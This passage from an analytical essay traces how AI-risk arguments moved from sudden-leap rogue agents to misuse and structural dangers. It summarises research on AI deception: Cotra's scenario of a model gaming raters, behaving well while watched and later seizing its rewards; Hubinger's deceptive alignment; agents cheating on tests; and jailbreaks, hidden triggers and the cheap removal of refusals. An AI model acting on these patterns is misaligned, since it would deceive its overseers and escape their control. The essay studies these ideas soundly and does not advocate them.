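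Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but kept the concern about alignment. They argue that if companies deploy advanced AI throughout the economy before anyone has solved alignment, human values will gradually lose their influence over what happens. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap in ability between the best AI system and the next best, whereas this gradual loss depends on the gap between AI systems and people, so it could happen even if ten evenly matched systems kept one another in check.

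Christiano described two forms of this. In the first, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. A system told to cut crime might learn to cut the number of reported crimes. In the second, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided on whether such outcomes would count as existential. The version without a leap has lasted. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with "competent non-aligned agents" and requires only that they become highly competent, however long that takes.

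Adamczewski also discussed three risks unrelated to alignment: that people might misuse AI, that it might make war between great powers more likely, and that competition might erode what people value. The first is the misuse claim, and the other two belong to the structural claim. None of them relies crucially on a sudden jump. But he found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and that the harms unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

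A comment under *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, apparently a draft entry for Rohin Shah's newsletter on alignment research, raises another difficulty, which is that it isn't clear why these risks should be specific to AI when any important technology might help a tyrant or start a war. This remark is in the comment's summary of the study, so the doubt may be Adamczewski's as much as Shah's. In the opinion that follows, the commenter says that the risks unrelated to alignment could be real but that he has no idea how likely they are. That was fair in 2019, but researchers have since filled in some of the detail. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, for instance, describes a version of every misuse scenario found in an earlier survey of the field, including an unusually destructive war waged with AI that does exactly what its owners want.

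By 2019, some people had repaired the misaligned-agent claim by removing its weakest assumption. Others had added the misuse and structural claims alongside it, and only this second change broadened the arguments.

### How old the broader worries are

The fear that our creations will turn on us is older than the worries about misuse and competition. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces this fear back to *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler, and describes most thinking about it before 2000 as extremely speculative. But the other two worries aren't recent additions either. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, twelve years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence alongside engineered diseases and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He also imagined a small group controlling the first superintelligence, choosing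 its goals and using it to set up a repressive world government, and he worried that evolutionary pressures might erode our core values.

The early participant who told Ngo that his warning was unfair to the founders gave examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. One was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This proposal would have little point if one could trust people's present values with unlimited power. Earlier still, Yudkowsky had written about a "SysOp Scenario", in which an AI in effect replaces the laws of physics with safer rules, partly so that nobody can exploit vulnerabilities in the real ones. The commenter also recalled that some people had wanted a single decision-maker in charge of the world, both because they expected a fast intelligence explosion and because they feared that competition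 among many powers would end badly whatever anyone intended.

This evidence counts against the claim of a retreat, because nobody can have invented a worry in reply to criticism that came years later. But it also counts against the present reply. If the founders already had misuse and competition in mind in the early 2000s, the AI systems of the 2020s aren't the source of those worries and at most explain why people began to stress them.

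And people did begin to stress them. In a talk in October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the idea of worrying about superintelligence. His main concern was near-term misuse, and he thought talk of the distant future might distract from it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) treats misuse as a different kind of danger and calls the fear of distraction misplaced. So it was the critic who brought up misuse, while MIRI, which Pressman links to the talk of bioweapons, was explaining why its own subject was something else.

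Newcomers to the field may account for part of the change. One commenter under Adamczewski's study wrote that some people in 2010 surely saw misuse as the main risk from AI, and suggested that the field had since expanded to include them. If so, the field's average argument could have changed a great deal without any individual changing theirs.

### From one leap to gradual progress

Garfinkel calls the older picture the "brain in a box", a phrase he borrows from Yudkowsky. In this picture, AI does narrow jobs and barely affects the world for years, and then, within a month or even a day, somebody has a machine that roughly matches a person at everything. Garfinkel finds it at least as natural to imagine AI systems gradually taking on a wider range of tasks, acting more independently and working over longer time horizons. By the time one machine could do everything a person can, it would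 already be far better than people at most of it, and many other very capable machines would exist too. Developments since then have been much closer to this gradual picture, with several companies releasing systems of similar ability one after another.

Gradual progress weakens Bostrom's version of the misaligned-agent claim. Garfinkel expects relatively competent systems to fail without destroying the world before anyone relies on systems whose failures could do so. He compares this with climate change, which people are handling badly but would handle much worse if they woke up one day to a different climate. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that the fear of alien drives in a powerful machine "has real force", but argues that it is less worrying for systems of intermediate ability, because developers don't need to build a system whose long-term aims they would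 be happy to see pursued to the extreme.

The commenter who wrote in a newsletter style doubted that people would fix misalignment early. Even if they could see the problem, it might be hard to fix, and they would have a reason to keep using a system that was "aligned enough" to be useful. Another commenter on the study was confident that a transition lasting two hundred years would be slow enough, but became less confident the faster the transition was. One could imagine decades of worsening accidents, each followed by a bitter political fight, with some countries banning research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. Gradual progress gives people chances to learn, and this scenario is a reasonable account of how they might waste them, but it no longer supports a confident prediction of doom.

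The same change also strengthens the misuse claim. If a machine went from harmless to all-powerful in a month, terrorists would hardly have time to use it. If progress is gradual, there may be years when systems can help someone make a weapon but are nowhere near able to overthrow anyone.

The structural claim gains support too, since a race requires several competitive companies. One commenter pointed out, however, that an arms race makes most sense to people who expect a sudden jump to reward whoever gets there first. A company that expected its rivals to catch up within months would have less to gain from cutting corners, but it could still lose customers by falling behind, which is often reason enough to cut them.

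Dropping the leap also makes the claims harder to tell apart. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel noted that people spoke less of machines quickly wiping us out and more of humanity "losing control of its future". He asked when humanity had ever had such control. Nobody chose farming, or the states, slavery and epidemics that came with it. He suggested more precise versions of the worry, such as that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that we might miss a rare chance to coordinate. But all of these could happen with AI systems that behave roughly as their users intend. The world missed its chance to put nuclear weapons under international control in the 1940s because of politics, and better engineering wouldn't have helped. Once the disaster is no longer sudden, he wrote, "concerns about misaligned AI start to bleed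 into broader AI governance concerns".

This offers an innocent explanation for some of the broadening. A person can start with the misaligned-agent claim, accept that progress will be gradual, work out what would then go wrong, and arrive at a claim much like the structural one without dodging any questions.

### From a written objective to trained behaviour

The paperclip story assumes that somebody states an objective that inevitably leaves something out, and that a machine takes it literally. Garfinkel objected that developers no longer worked like this. He recalled that the chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving machines goals had about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Nobody can write down what makes an image a face, or every movement that keeps a helicopter in the air, yet developers had trained systems to handle both. He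 asked why human preferences should be different.

Chatbots have made this point much stronger. Developers train them first on a huge amount of human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers. A chatbot asked how a factory could produce more paperclips will suggest an extra shift or a better wire supplier. It has learned most of what people leave unsaid in such a request, without anyone having to list it.

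Garfinkel also objected to the idea that a machine's goals will probably be bad because most possible goals are. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he said, but we don't expect to fly in such a plane. The result depends on the process that selects the design. Training selects for behaviour that people like, which is at least some reason to expect a better result than a random draw. Drexler (2019) objected more generally, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that studies of superintelligence had typically cast AI as the mind of a rational agent that maximises some measure of value, an idealised picture of a human decision-maker. He thought current technology pointed to a different model, "comprehensive AI services".

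A defender of the older view can answer that a system may understand what people want without wanting it too. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* restates the misaligned-agent claim for systems that learn from human feedback, so the claim doesn't depend on anybody writing down a bad objective. She imagines a company called Magma training a system called Alex. Alex's human raters have predictable biases and will sometimes mark an honest answer down and a dishonest one up. If Alex is capable enough to predict their ratings, it gets more reward by working out what they will favor than by doing what its developers meant. It looks well behaved throughout because the raters reward that appearance. Later, when fewer people are watching, it can secure its rewards more reliably by taking control of them. Cotra didn't think a takeover was certain,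 but it was her best guess of what would happen if companies raced ahead without specific efforts to prevent it.

In Evan Hubinger's account of deceptive alignment, the system has a different motive. It picks up rough substitutes for the goals its developers intended, learns how its training works, and comes to hold those substitutes as long-term goals. It then behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, thinks this is very improbable. But he excludes systems that aim directly at reward, so someone could accept his figure and still worry about Alex.

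The change from written to trained goals badly damages the paperclip version of the misaligned-agent claim, but not Cotra's. The paperclip version was the simplest argument for the claim, and it relied on nobody being able to write the goal down. Cotra's version relies on nobody being sure which goal the training produced. It is harder to test, because Alex would also behave well, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence than it looks.

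The change in AI systems strengthens the misuse claim and does little to weaken it. In Bostrom's story a human villain hardly mattered, because no human could control the machine for long. A system that understands vague instructions will also understand a murderer's, and its training text is likely to include much about chemistry and computer security. Developers can train it to refuse, but that is another behaviour they have to get right. The change strengthens the structural claim less. People may more easily grow dependent on a system trained to please them, and raters' approval is the kind of easily measured goal that worried Christiano.

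### From the laboratory to the market

Early discussions of AI risk were often about whether a dangerous AI confined to a sealed computer could persuade its keepers to let it out. Companies instead sold access to their AI systems and connected them to the internet, and millions of people now give them email, documents and code.

This matters most for the misuse claim. Only laboratory staff, owners and thieves can misuse a system that stays in a laboratory, but anyone with an account can try to misuse one that is on sale. The structural claim also requires wide use, because no society can depend on a system that very few people are allowed to use.

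The effect on the misaligned-agent claim is mixed. A large public finds faults that a small team would miss, and the company can correct them in the next version. Bostrom's argument ruled out this kind of trial and error. On the other hand, a system that already has people's passwords doesn't need to escape, and Christiano and Grace's gradual version begins with widespread use before anyone has solved alignment. The laboratory stage also still exists, because a company normally uses its newest system internally for some time before selling it.

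*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is an example of responding openly to these changes. It says that discussions of existential risk tend to assume AI of at least human level, and that some of the resulting worries are valid and deserve attention. It then argues that less powerful systems, including those already in use, belong in the discussion too. It presents this argument as an addition, and neither drops the misaligned-agent claim nor uses the addition to support it.

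The broadening therefore looks like a sensible response to changes in AI systems. All three changes strengthen the misuse and structural claims. The first two weaken the misaligned-agent claim as Bostrom argued it, and the third strengthens that claim in some ways and weakens it in others. A sincere person who followed the technology would have shifted some of their worry from rogue machines to people and institutions.

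### The turn to long tasks

More recent training methods have the opposite effect. Developers now train AI agents by reinforcement on long tasks. For example, an agent might work on a piece of software for hours and receive a reward only if the program passes its tests at the end. Planning is of little use in just imitating text, but when the reward comes at the end of a long task, training reinforces whatever led to it, which can include planning ahead, getting round obstacles and sometimes cheating on the tests.

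*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about Cotra's and Hubinger's stories, helps show how much this adds. It describes a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it for food when a note sounds. If the rat starts six steps away and walks all six, we predict its behaviour better by treating it as aiming at the food than by listing its movements. The essay calls this directedness "internal coherence" and the ability to get past obstacles "behavioural flexibility". A cactus has some internal coherence but little behavioural flexibility, since it keeps growing spines in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. The essay accepted that companies were training AI systems to have both.

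But the takeover stories also require the system to form preferences about the world that reach beyond its current training task and hold in every context, and to plan to satisfy them. The author calls this combination "consequentialist planning" and finds the arguments for expecting it unconvincing. Training on long tasks clearly encourages planning, but it is less clear that it encourages preferences about what happens after the task, because the reward still arrives when the task ends.

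The author had nonetheless agreed with a reader that sufficiently long training episodes would add to the existential risk. The reader had proposed keeping AI safe by giving it short jobs with an end that people can check, such as designing a building's structure in an hour. The reader warned against having a system put up the building, with a penalty if it fell down within ten years. So a sceptic had identified in advance a development that ought to make people more worried, and the industry has since moved in that direction.

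Advocates who say their arguments changed because AI systems did must keep revising them as the systems change. In 2023 a fair-minded advocate might have given rogue agents less weight than in 2014, but should by now have restored some of that weight. Critics who cited chatbots' good behavior as evidence against the misaligned-agent claim should likewise revise their view. Incidents with recent agents are also relevant, though how to interpret them is a separate question. Someone who returns to the bailey because the systems have changed brings new support for it.

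A few advocates can't use the reply. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts a very large shift in AI research away from today's language models, and that alignment will be hard in whatever comes next. On this view, the good behaviour of chatbots is no reason to relax, because chatbots were never the systems to worry about. This position is consistent and doesn't change the subject, but anyone who holds it should give as little weight to an alarming experiment on a language model as to a reassuring one.

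### The dates and the doubters

Ngo published his list of arguments in January 2019, and Adamczewski wrote his study the following month. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so neither the sale of AI to millions of people nor the good behaviour of chatbots can explain a shift that Ngo and Adamczewski had documented almost four years earlier.

AI had changed in some ways by 2019. One commenter under Ngo's post argued that successes in narrow areas had made it more believable that people could build every part of a dangerous system directly. If taking over the world required five abilities instead of five hundred, there would be no need to assume that a machine must first invent most of them itself. Here the technology did change the argument, although the change concerns the route to a misaligned agent, not misuse. But Robin Hanson had argued against the sudden jump in a public debate with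 Yudkowsky in 2008, well before deep learning took off. So some people must have changed their argument because a critic had a good point.

It is reasonable to change an argument in response to good criticism, but that is a different defence from saying that AI systems changed. Anyone who uses it also concedes that the arguments changed under criticism, which is one of the things critics must show to support the motte-and-bailey charge. The change in AI systems better explains why people are right to make a broad case now than why they first made it.

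The better test of honesty is whether people adjusted their confidence as the arguments changed. Garfinkel, for example, was first drawn to the subject by reading *Superintelligence*, and he found the classic arguments quite convincing. By 2020 he had several objections to them. He was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but many of these amounted to a couple of blog posts. He told Lempel and colleagues that if the whole case for treating AI as an existential risk rested on those posts, he wouldn't feel comfortable advocating for millions of dollars in funding or for lots of people to change careers. He still wanted the field to grow, since it was neglected and offered plausible ways to do good, but he objected to telling people that AI was the most important problem by a huge margin. He had lowered his confidence and asked for less as a result, and he said both in public while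 working in the field.

Two writers changed their policy preferences along with their view of the risk. In the comments on *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a reader described hostile actors who might deliberately build AI with dangerous goals. Critics complain about this shift from agents that go wrong by themselves to people who make them go wrong. The author agreed that the risk was worth worrying about, but said that it called for different precautions and that they would now prefer extra safety funding to go to misuse and structural risks over misalignment. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, reports that his scepticism about the treacherous turn, among other things, makes him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation.

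Such people exist, but these three examples are weak evidence of how common they are. Someone who writes an essay about their doubts is hardly typical, and none of the three belongs to the group that Pressman accuses.

### What researchers said when asked

The best source of numbers is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, including MIRI, and received 75 responses. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

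| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Many systems accidentally learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically |
| Easy-to-measure goals | Systems pursue what is measurable in place of what people care about |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war |
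| Other | Anything else |

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median researcher gave them 50% in total. This is more than the sum of their separate medians because medians don't add up the way averages do. The researchers disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of researchers gave at least three of the options 10% or less. They also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

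The survey is evidence that the broadening was at least partly sincere. Two years before ChatGPT, the typical respondent attributed half of the risk to causes other than misaligned AI. Someone who raised misuse only as a tactic would have had little reason to do so in a questionnaire from colleagues, with no lawmakers to influence.

Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This may not be the honest revision that the reply predicts, because the question assumed a catastrophe and asked how likely each scenario was to be the cause. Suppose a researcher once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with eight percentage points for "Superintelligence" and two for everything else. If she comes to doubt the sudden leap and halves the eight, her total falls to 6% and the scenario's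 share falls from 80% to 67%. If she never doubts it but starts to worry about war and adds eight points for that, the share falls to about 44% while her total rises to 18%. If she halves the eight but still says 10%, she needs to explain where the other four points came from. The survey would record a lower figure in all three cases, but critics have reason to complain only about the last. Clarke and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that respondents may simply have come to think that some other disaster would happen first.

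The older surveys don't show what people thought of any single scenario before the arguments changed. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey of 550 people, in which researchers in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20% and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Both figures are for all scenarios combined.

There may also be good reasons for worry to outlast the argument that first produced it. A commenter under Adamczewski's study had the impression that many people moved by the sudden leap argument had always given such a leap less than even odds but thought it worth preparing for anyway. Learning that it was even less likely would therefore change their plans only a little. bgarfinkel offers a less flattering explanation. When people first hear of a possible catastrophe, they may give it something like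 10%, and closer study usually brings the figure down. Researchers can study climate change this way, using tested models and a historical record, but they can't do the same for misaligned AI, so worry about it stays near where it started. He thinks it can be perfectly rational to go on worrying most about the risk one understands least. But if his explanation is right, the worry's survival for years is very little evidence about whether the danger is real.

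A newer poll suggests that the emphasis has kept moving. Sixteen people at the Existential Security Summit ranked nine problems by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. Human concentration of power through AI came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. The person who ran the poll warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed. He also thought that AI safety still received perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as preventing such concentrations of power. A respondent could therefore rank concentration of power first because an extra person might do more good there, while still considering misaligned AI the greater danger.

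## The reply that the danger lies in AI's power, whoever directs it

Some advocates deny that they ever changed the subject. They say the danger was always the power that AI gives to whoever or whatever directs it, so terrorists and rogue machines are two examples of one problem. Nielsen (2025) sets out this view at length in *ASI existential risk*, where he asks why well-informed people disagree so sharply about whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) might end humanity. He assumes that somebody has already built ASI, meaning systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world.

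### From useful knowledge to ruin

Nielsen thinks that any deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped give us semiconductors, much of modern medicine, and nuclear weapons, and he doesn't see how people could have had the benefits without the danger. People want AI systems that discover how the world works, and he argues that those systems will find dangerous truths close to the helpful ones.

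AI then makes such truths easier to find and use. Building a weapon of mass destruction today takes rare expertise and a lot of money. Nielsen expects ASI to reduce both requirements, and to discover quickly what people might have taken centuries to find or never found. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design a pathogen and help release it. As evidence that some people do want to end the world, he describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. They fell far short of their aim, and Nielsen worries that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked. He also worries about the much larger number of people who want to dominate others, because competition among them could produce ever more dangerous weapons.

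Nielsen doesn't think aligning systems to refuse people like the cultist will keep working once many groups have systems of similar ability, though he grants that refusals have had some success in commercial chatbots. Armies and open-source developers will disagree with companies about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Refusals can also be cheap to remove. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen adds that making a system behave acceptably means following a social consensus that keeps shifting, while understanding reality is a fixed target.

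Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment and investigate cults, and they will have ASI to help them. He expects fixing problems as they arise to work well for a while, but to fail if the abilities of individuals grow faster than institutions can adapt. He also expects "a major discontinuity in individual capability". This resembles the discontinuity assumption, except that the leap is in what one person can do compared with what the police and public health services can handle, rather than in one system's abilities compared with all the others'. Anyone who rejected the earlier assumption for lack of evidence can ask for evidence of this one too.

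All this leads to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which the technology that could devastate civilisation is also cheap and easy to make. Nobody knows of such a technology, and Nielsen says that neither he nor a sceptical acquaintance can prove their instincts about whether one exists. He reasons that if ASI can take over the world, a rogue ASI is one more technology that ruins whoever invents it. Rogue ASI is the most discussed instance of the hypothesis, but for Nielsen the power is what matters, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines".

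Nielsen thinks the emphasis on rogue ASI has done harm in two ways. People who find rogue machines implausible conclude that AI poses no existential risk. And people who take the risk seriously work on alignment, which makes AI systems more useful and easier to sell, and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

Some of his audience thought he meant that rogue ASI won't occur, and others thought he was worried about misuse but not about agents. He emphatically rejects both readings. He expects developers to build agents with their own interests because such agents will be profitable, and he points out that people have already handed deadly decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, for example, was designed to launch nuclear missiles automatically if the leadership was dead. In a postscript, he concedes that the second reading is "in some sense literally true"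 but says it misses the point, because how people deal with misuse strongly affects what happens with rogue ASI, and vice versa.

That concession matters for the charge because the steps about dual-use knowledge, falling costs and unstable refusals would hold even if every machine did exactly as its user asked. They support the misuse claim. Putting rogue ASI under the same heading shows how the two dangers are alike, but adds no reason to expect a machine to go rogue. Nielsen gives reasons for that too, and a critic who disputes the misaligned-agent claim will want to examine them separately.

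### How vulnerable is the world?

Nielsen's later talk, *Which Future?* (2026), keeps the argument but changes its focus. He begins with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert reacted. He uses the test to show that nature can hold destructive possibilities that even outstanding scientists fail to foresee.

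He now thinks it better to treat vulnerability as a spectrum than to ask whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. The world moves along that spectrum as technology and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, smaller groups could plausibly do world-changing damage with far fewer resources. He calls this the "vulnerable world problem" and asks what ideas and institutions would let people explore technology without destroying themselves. He thinks people have a real choice about which technologies to explore, since almost all possible technologies will never be invented.

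He also separates *technical alignment*, work on the AI systems themselves, from *external alignment*, making the world around them safe. Societies prevent fires with fire codes, resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, not by making matches that refuse to burn houses. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014. He now calls a powerful and stably aligned AI system an oxymoron, and describes loss of control as "a special case" of too much concentrated destructive power. For him, the "real alignment problem" is how a civilisation can keep itself safe while preserving humane values. Technical alignment is part of that, because nobody wants AI systems going rogue, but it serves the larger goal.

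The spectrum is more accurate than a yes-or-no hypothesis, and it is also much easier to defend. Hardly anyone would deny that the world is somewhat vulnerable, or that bioengineering has made it more so, but many would deny that there is an undiscovered, cheap technology that could end civilisation and that a machine will find it. An advocate could therefore defend the mild claim and then demand restrictions that only the extreme one would justify. This would be a new motte-and-bailey doctrine that doesn't depend on AI going rogue. Nielsen states the extreme claim openly. He says that the discovery of recipes for such technologies is what worries him most about ASI, and that he finds it very likely.

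His evidence is hard for an outsider to weigh, though, because he cut a section on particular pandemic agents from the published talk. All of the material was public, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He notes that critics can call such a discussion vague if it leaves out the details and irresponsible if it includes them. He was surely right to leave them out, but readers therefore have to take part of the case on trust.

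### Where misuse ends and malfunction begins

If the danger is power, it may not matter much whether a catastrophe counts as misuse or as an accident. David Krueger, who works on AI safety, objected to both labels in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. Calling a disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable, when the people responsible may not have taken an obvious risk seriously. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended harm, yet almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. For example, if a chief executive releases an agent after hearing that it might escape, and it does, the executive hasn't misused it, but it would be odd to call the escape unforeseen.

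In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a distinction between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. He agreed that this didn't match the split between accident and misuse. For example, if two countries each told an AI system to win a war and the fighting killed everyone, the systems would have obeyed, and the governments need not have been malicious. Krueger replied that neither government would have intended that outcome, and that people's intentions are better thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes called his distinction "pretty solid", though not rock solid, and regarded the unclear cases as exceptions.

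Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, considered someone who tries to become dictator with the help of an AI but fails to align it. He would count this as an accident, because your intentions don't matter if you can't direct the machine. This is a sensible way to settle the mixed cases. It also shows what the distinction is for, since the outcome would have been the same with a better person in the would-be dictator's place.

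Richard Ngo goes further than Krueger. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published in October 2024, he argues that the distinction is losing its basis as AI systems turn from tools into agents. Someone can misuse an agent by telling it to do something harmful by itself. The agent then plans, hides and gathers resources much as it would if it had chosen the harmful aim unprompted. Ngo doubts that people should classify threats mainly by how the agent came to have that aim.

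He finds the same similarity in technical work. Monitoring what an AI does requires many of the same tools as monitoring what its users ask for. An agent that hides its aims until later resembles one with a secret trigger planted by an outsider, because a particular input completely changes the behaviour of both. A hidden message that one AI uses to cause bad behaviour in another resembles a *jailbreak*, a prompt that a person writes to get around a system's refusals.

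Ngo thinks it matters more which groups are involved. People usually discuss biological weapons as something terrorists might make with freely available AI, which is a reason to restrict it. But he says states have probably built most of the worst ones and will have advanced AI whatever happens to open models. Someone who worries mainly about states might want more open AI, to help with defence. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders usually won't need to know whether the people or the machines are in charge.

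This proposal is good for someone who has to stop such a coalition. It works less well for someone who has to decide which systems a company may build, because the dispute is then about the first step. In the invented law about the sealed laboratory, vetted staff give the agent only harmless instructions, so any attempt to seize power would have to start with the agent. Critics deny that the agent would make such an attempt, and telling them that the later steps would look the same doesn't answer their objection.

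One danger can also increase another while remaining distinct from it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that when capable AI spreads to more groups, the risks of misuse and loss of control both rise. This holds even if the systems can't help with weapons, as long as they help with AI research, because more groups can then work at the frontier and a pause becomes harder to coordinate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes three barriers to winning a race to ASI: the risk of war with rivals, loss of control, and the concentration of power at home. Even if a state avoided the first two, whoever directed the ASI would gain unprecedented domestic power, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. Both works link the dangers causally but name them separately.

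### When every system obeys

In one account, AI could lead to catastrophe even if nobody intends harm and the AI does as it is told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

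Suppose a firm replaces its staff with AI systems that do exactly what its managers ask. Its costs fall, and its rivals have to copy it or lose business. As more firms do this, fewer people earn wages, and strikes and boycotts become less effective. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion in its favour. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose their say over what the economy does. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction.

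Kulveit and colleagues say that this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion about technical alignment through a different argument. But this is the structural claim, and a reader could accept all of it without believing that any machine will have aims of its own. The vocabulary may obscure this, because Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well anything satisfies what people want, and so write of a misaligned economy as well as misaligned AI. They define the word openly, but someone who quotes them as showing that "misalignment" could end humanity may leave listeners thinking of a rogue agent.

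Their story isn't only about obedient AI, either. They allow that people may hand a great deal of power to AI systems, some of which might in effect own themselves. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that "gradual disempowerment" lumps together several scenarios, only some of which make sense. An advocate who uses the term should say whether the AI systems are still following instructions.

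Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies, and this might slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer that each safeguard depends on the others, so voters trying to protect workers face companies buying influence over the state. This explains how resistance might fail, but not why it probably would. Jedlička's objection, though, would replace one structural danger with another. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists, because people will act on the expectation that it is coming.

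Two other works describe the broader danger without relying on a rogue machine. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats accidents and misuse as the immediate dangers, shaped by a wider social and technical system. He looks for structural risk in the social and technical conditions that precede harm and in the feedback loops that make it worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, concedes more to sceptics. He assumes that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip maximiser, that no single power dominates the world, and that change is slow enough for people to respond. He argues that AI could still cause several harms, such as disinformation, wider access to weapons and mass unemployment. These could make one another much worse, and together they might amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, false reports could leave a country too divided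 to agree on how to respond to a cyberattack.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to be worth exploring, as NASA engineers explore ways a mission might fail. An advocate who argues this way can't be secretly relying on the paperclipper scenario, because Bales's premises rule it out. His conclusion is correspondingly modest, since a case for further research is much weaker than a case for stopping AI development.

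### Objections and answers

Nielsen's argument seems to apply to any powerful technology. He imagines a sceptic who tells him that his real worry is scientific ingenuity, not ASI, and he agrees. But he thinks AI adds speed. Machines might find new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while laws, vaccines and building codes would still take years. He also raises an objection to his own view. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that each of their descendants would command a thousand times as much destructive power, but societies developed the rule of law and other institutions that kept the power in check. Nielsen thinks it foolish to count on the same luck again at a much faster pace. The appeal to speed makes his argument about AI again, but it depends on two forecasts, that ASI will greatly speed up discovery and that defences will lag behind.

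A commenter under a forum copy of Nielsen's essay doubted that anything outside biotechnology could be a recipe for ruin unless physicists were deeply wrong about nature. (The commenter had originally made an exception for nanotechnology too.) Nielsen replies in a postscript that failing to defend in a single domain would be enough, and that harm needn't be proportional to effort. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause billions of dollars in damage. But fire has never come close to ending civilisation, so the example shows only that small causes can have large effects and leaves open how large those effects can be.

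Nielsen thought his argument about alignment was obvious, and he was surprised that other readers, who regard alignment as the primary goal, often resisted it. His chief example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. Safety researchers developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race to build ASI. Some people who worry about rogue machines accept part of this. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which is pessimistic about humanity's prospects, says that most research on directing AI systems toward a goal probably also helps make them more capable.

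Nielsen's critics reply that only an aligned ASI could offer lasting safety. They say better institutions and defensive technologies merely buy time, whereas a machine could learn not to develop anything that human institutions can't keep up with. Byrnes argued that if one ASI is going to end up as a *singleton*, a single power with control of the world, then everything depends on what it wants, and alignment is the right aim after all. Nielsen answers that he never called alignment useless. An Olympic swimmer needs strong arms, but one who only lifted weights would swim badly. He says companies will pay for alignment because customers want obedient products, so people who want to help should work on what the market won't pay for. He thinks alignment work has probably hastened a singleton and also made one less likely, and he admits that the matter is very complicated.

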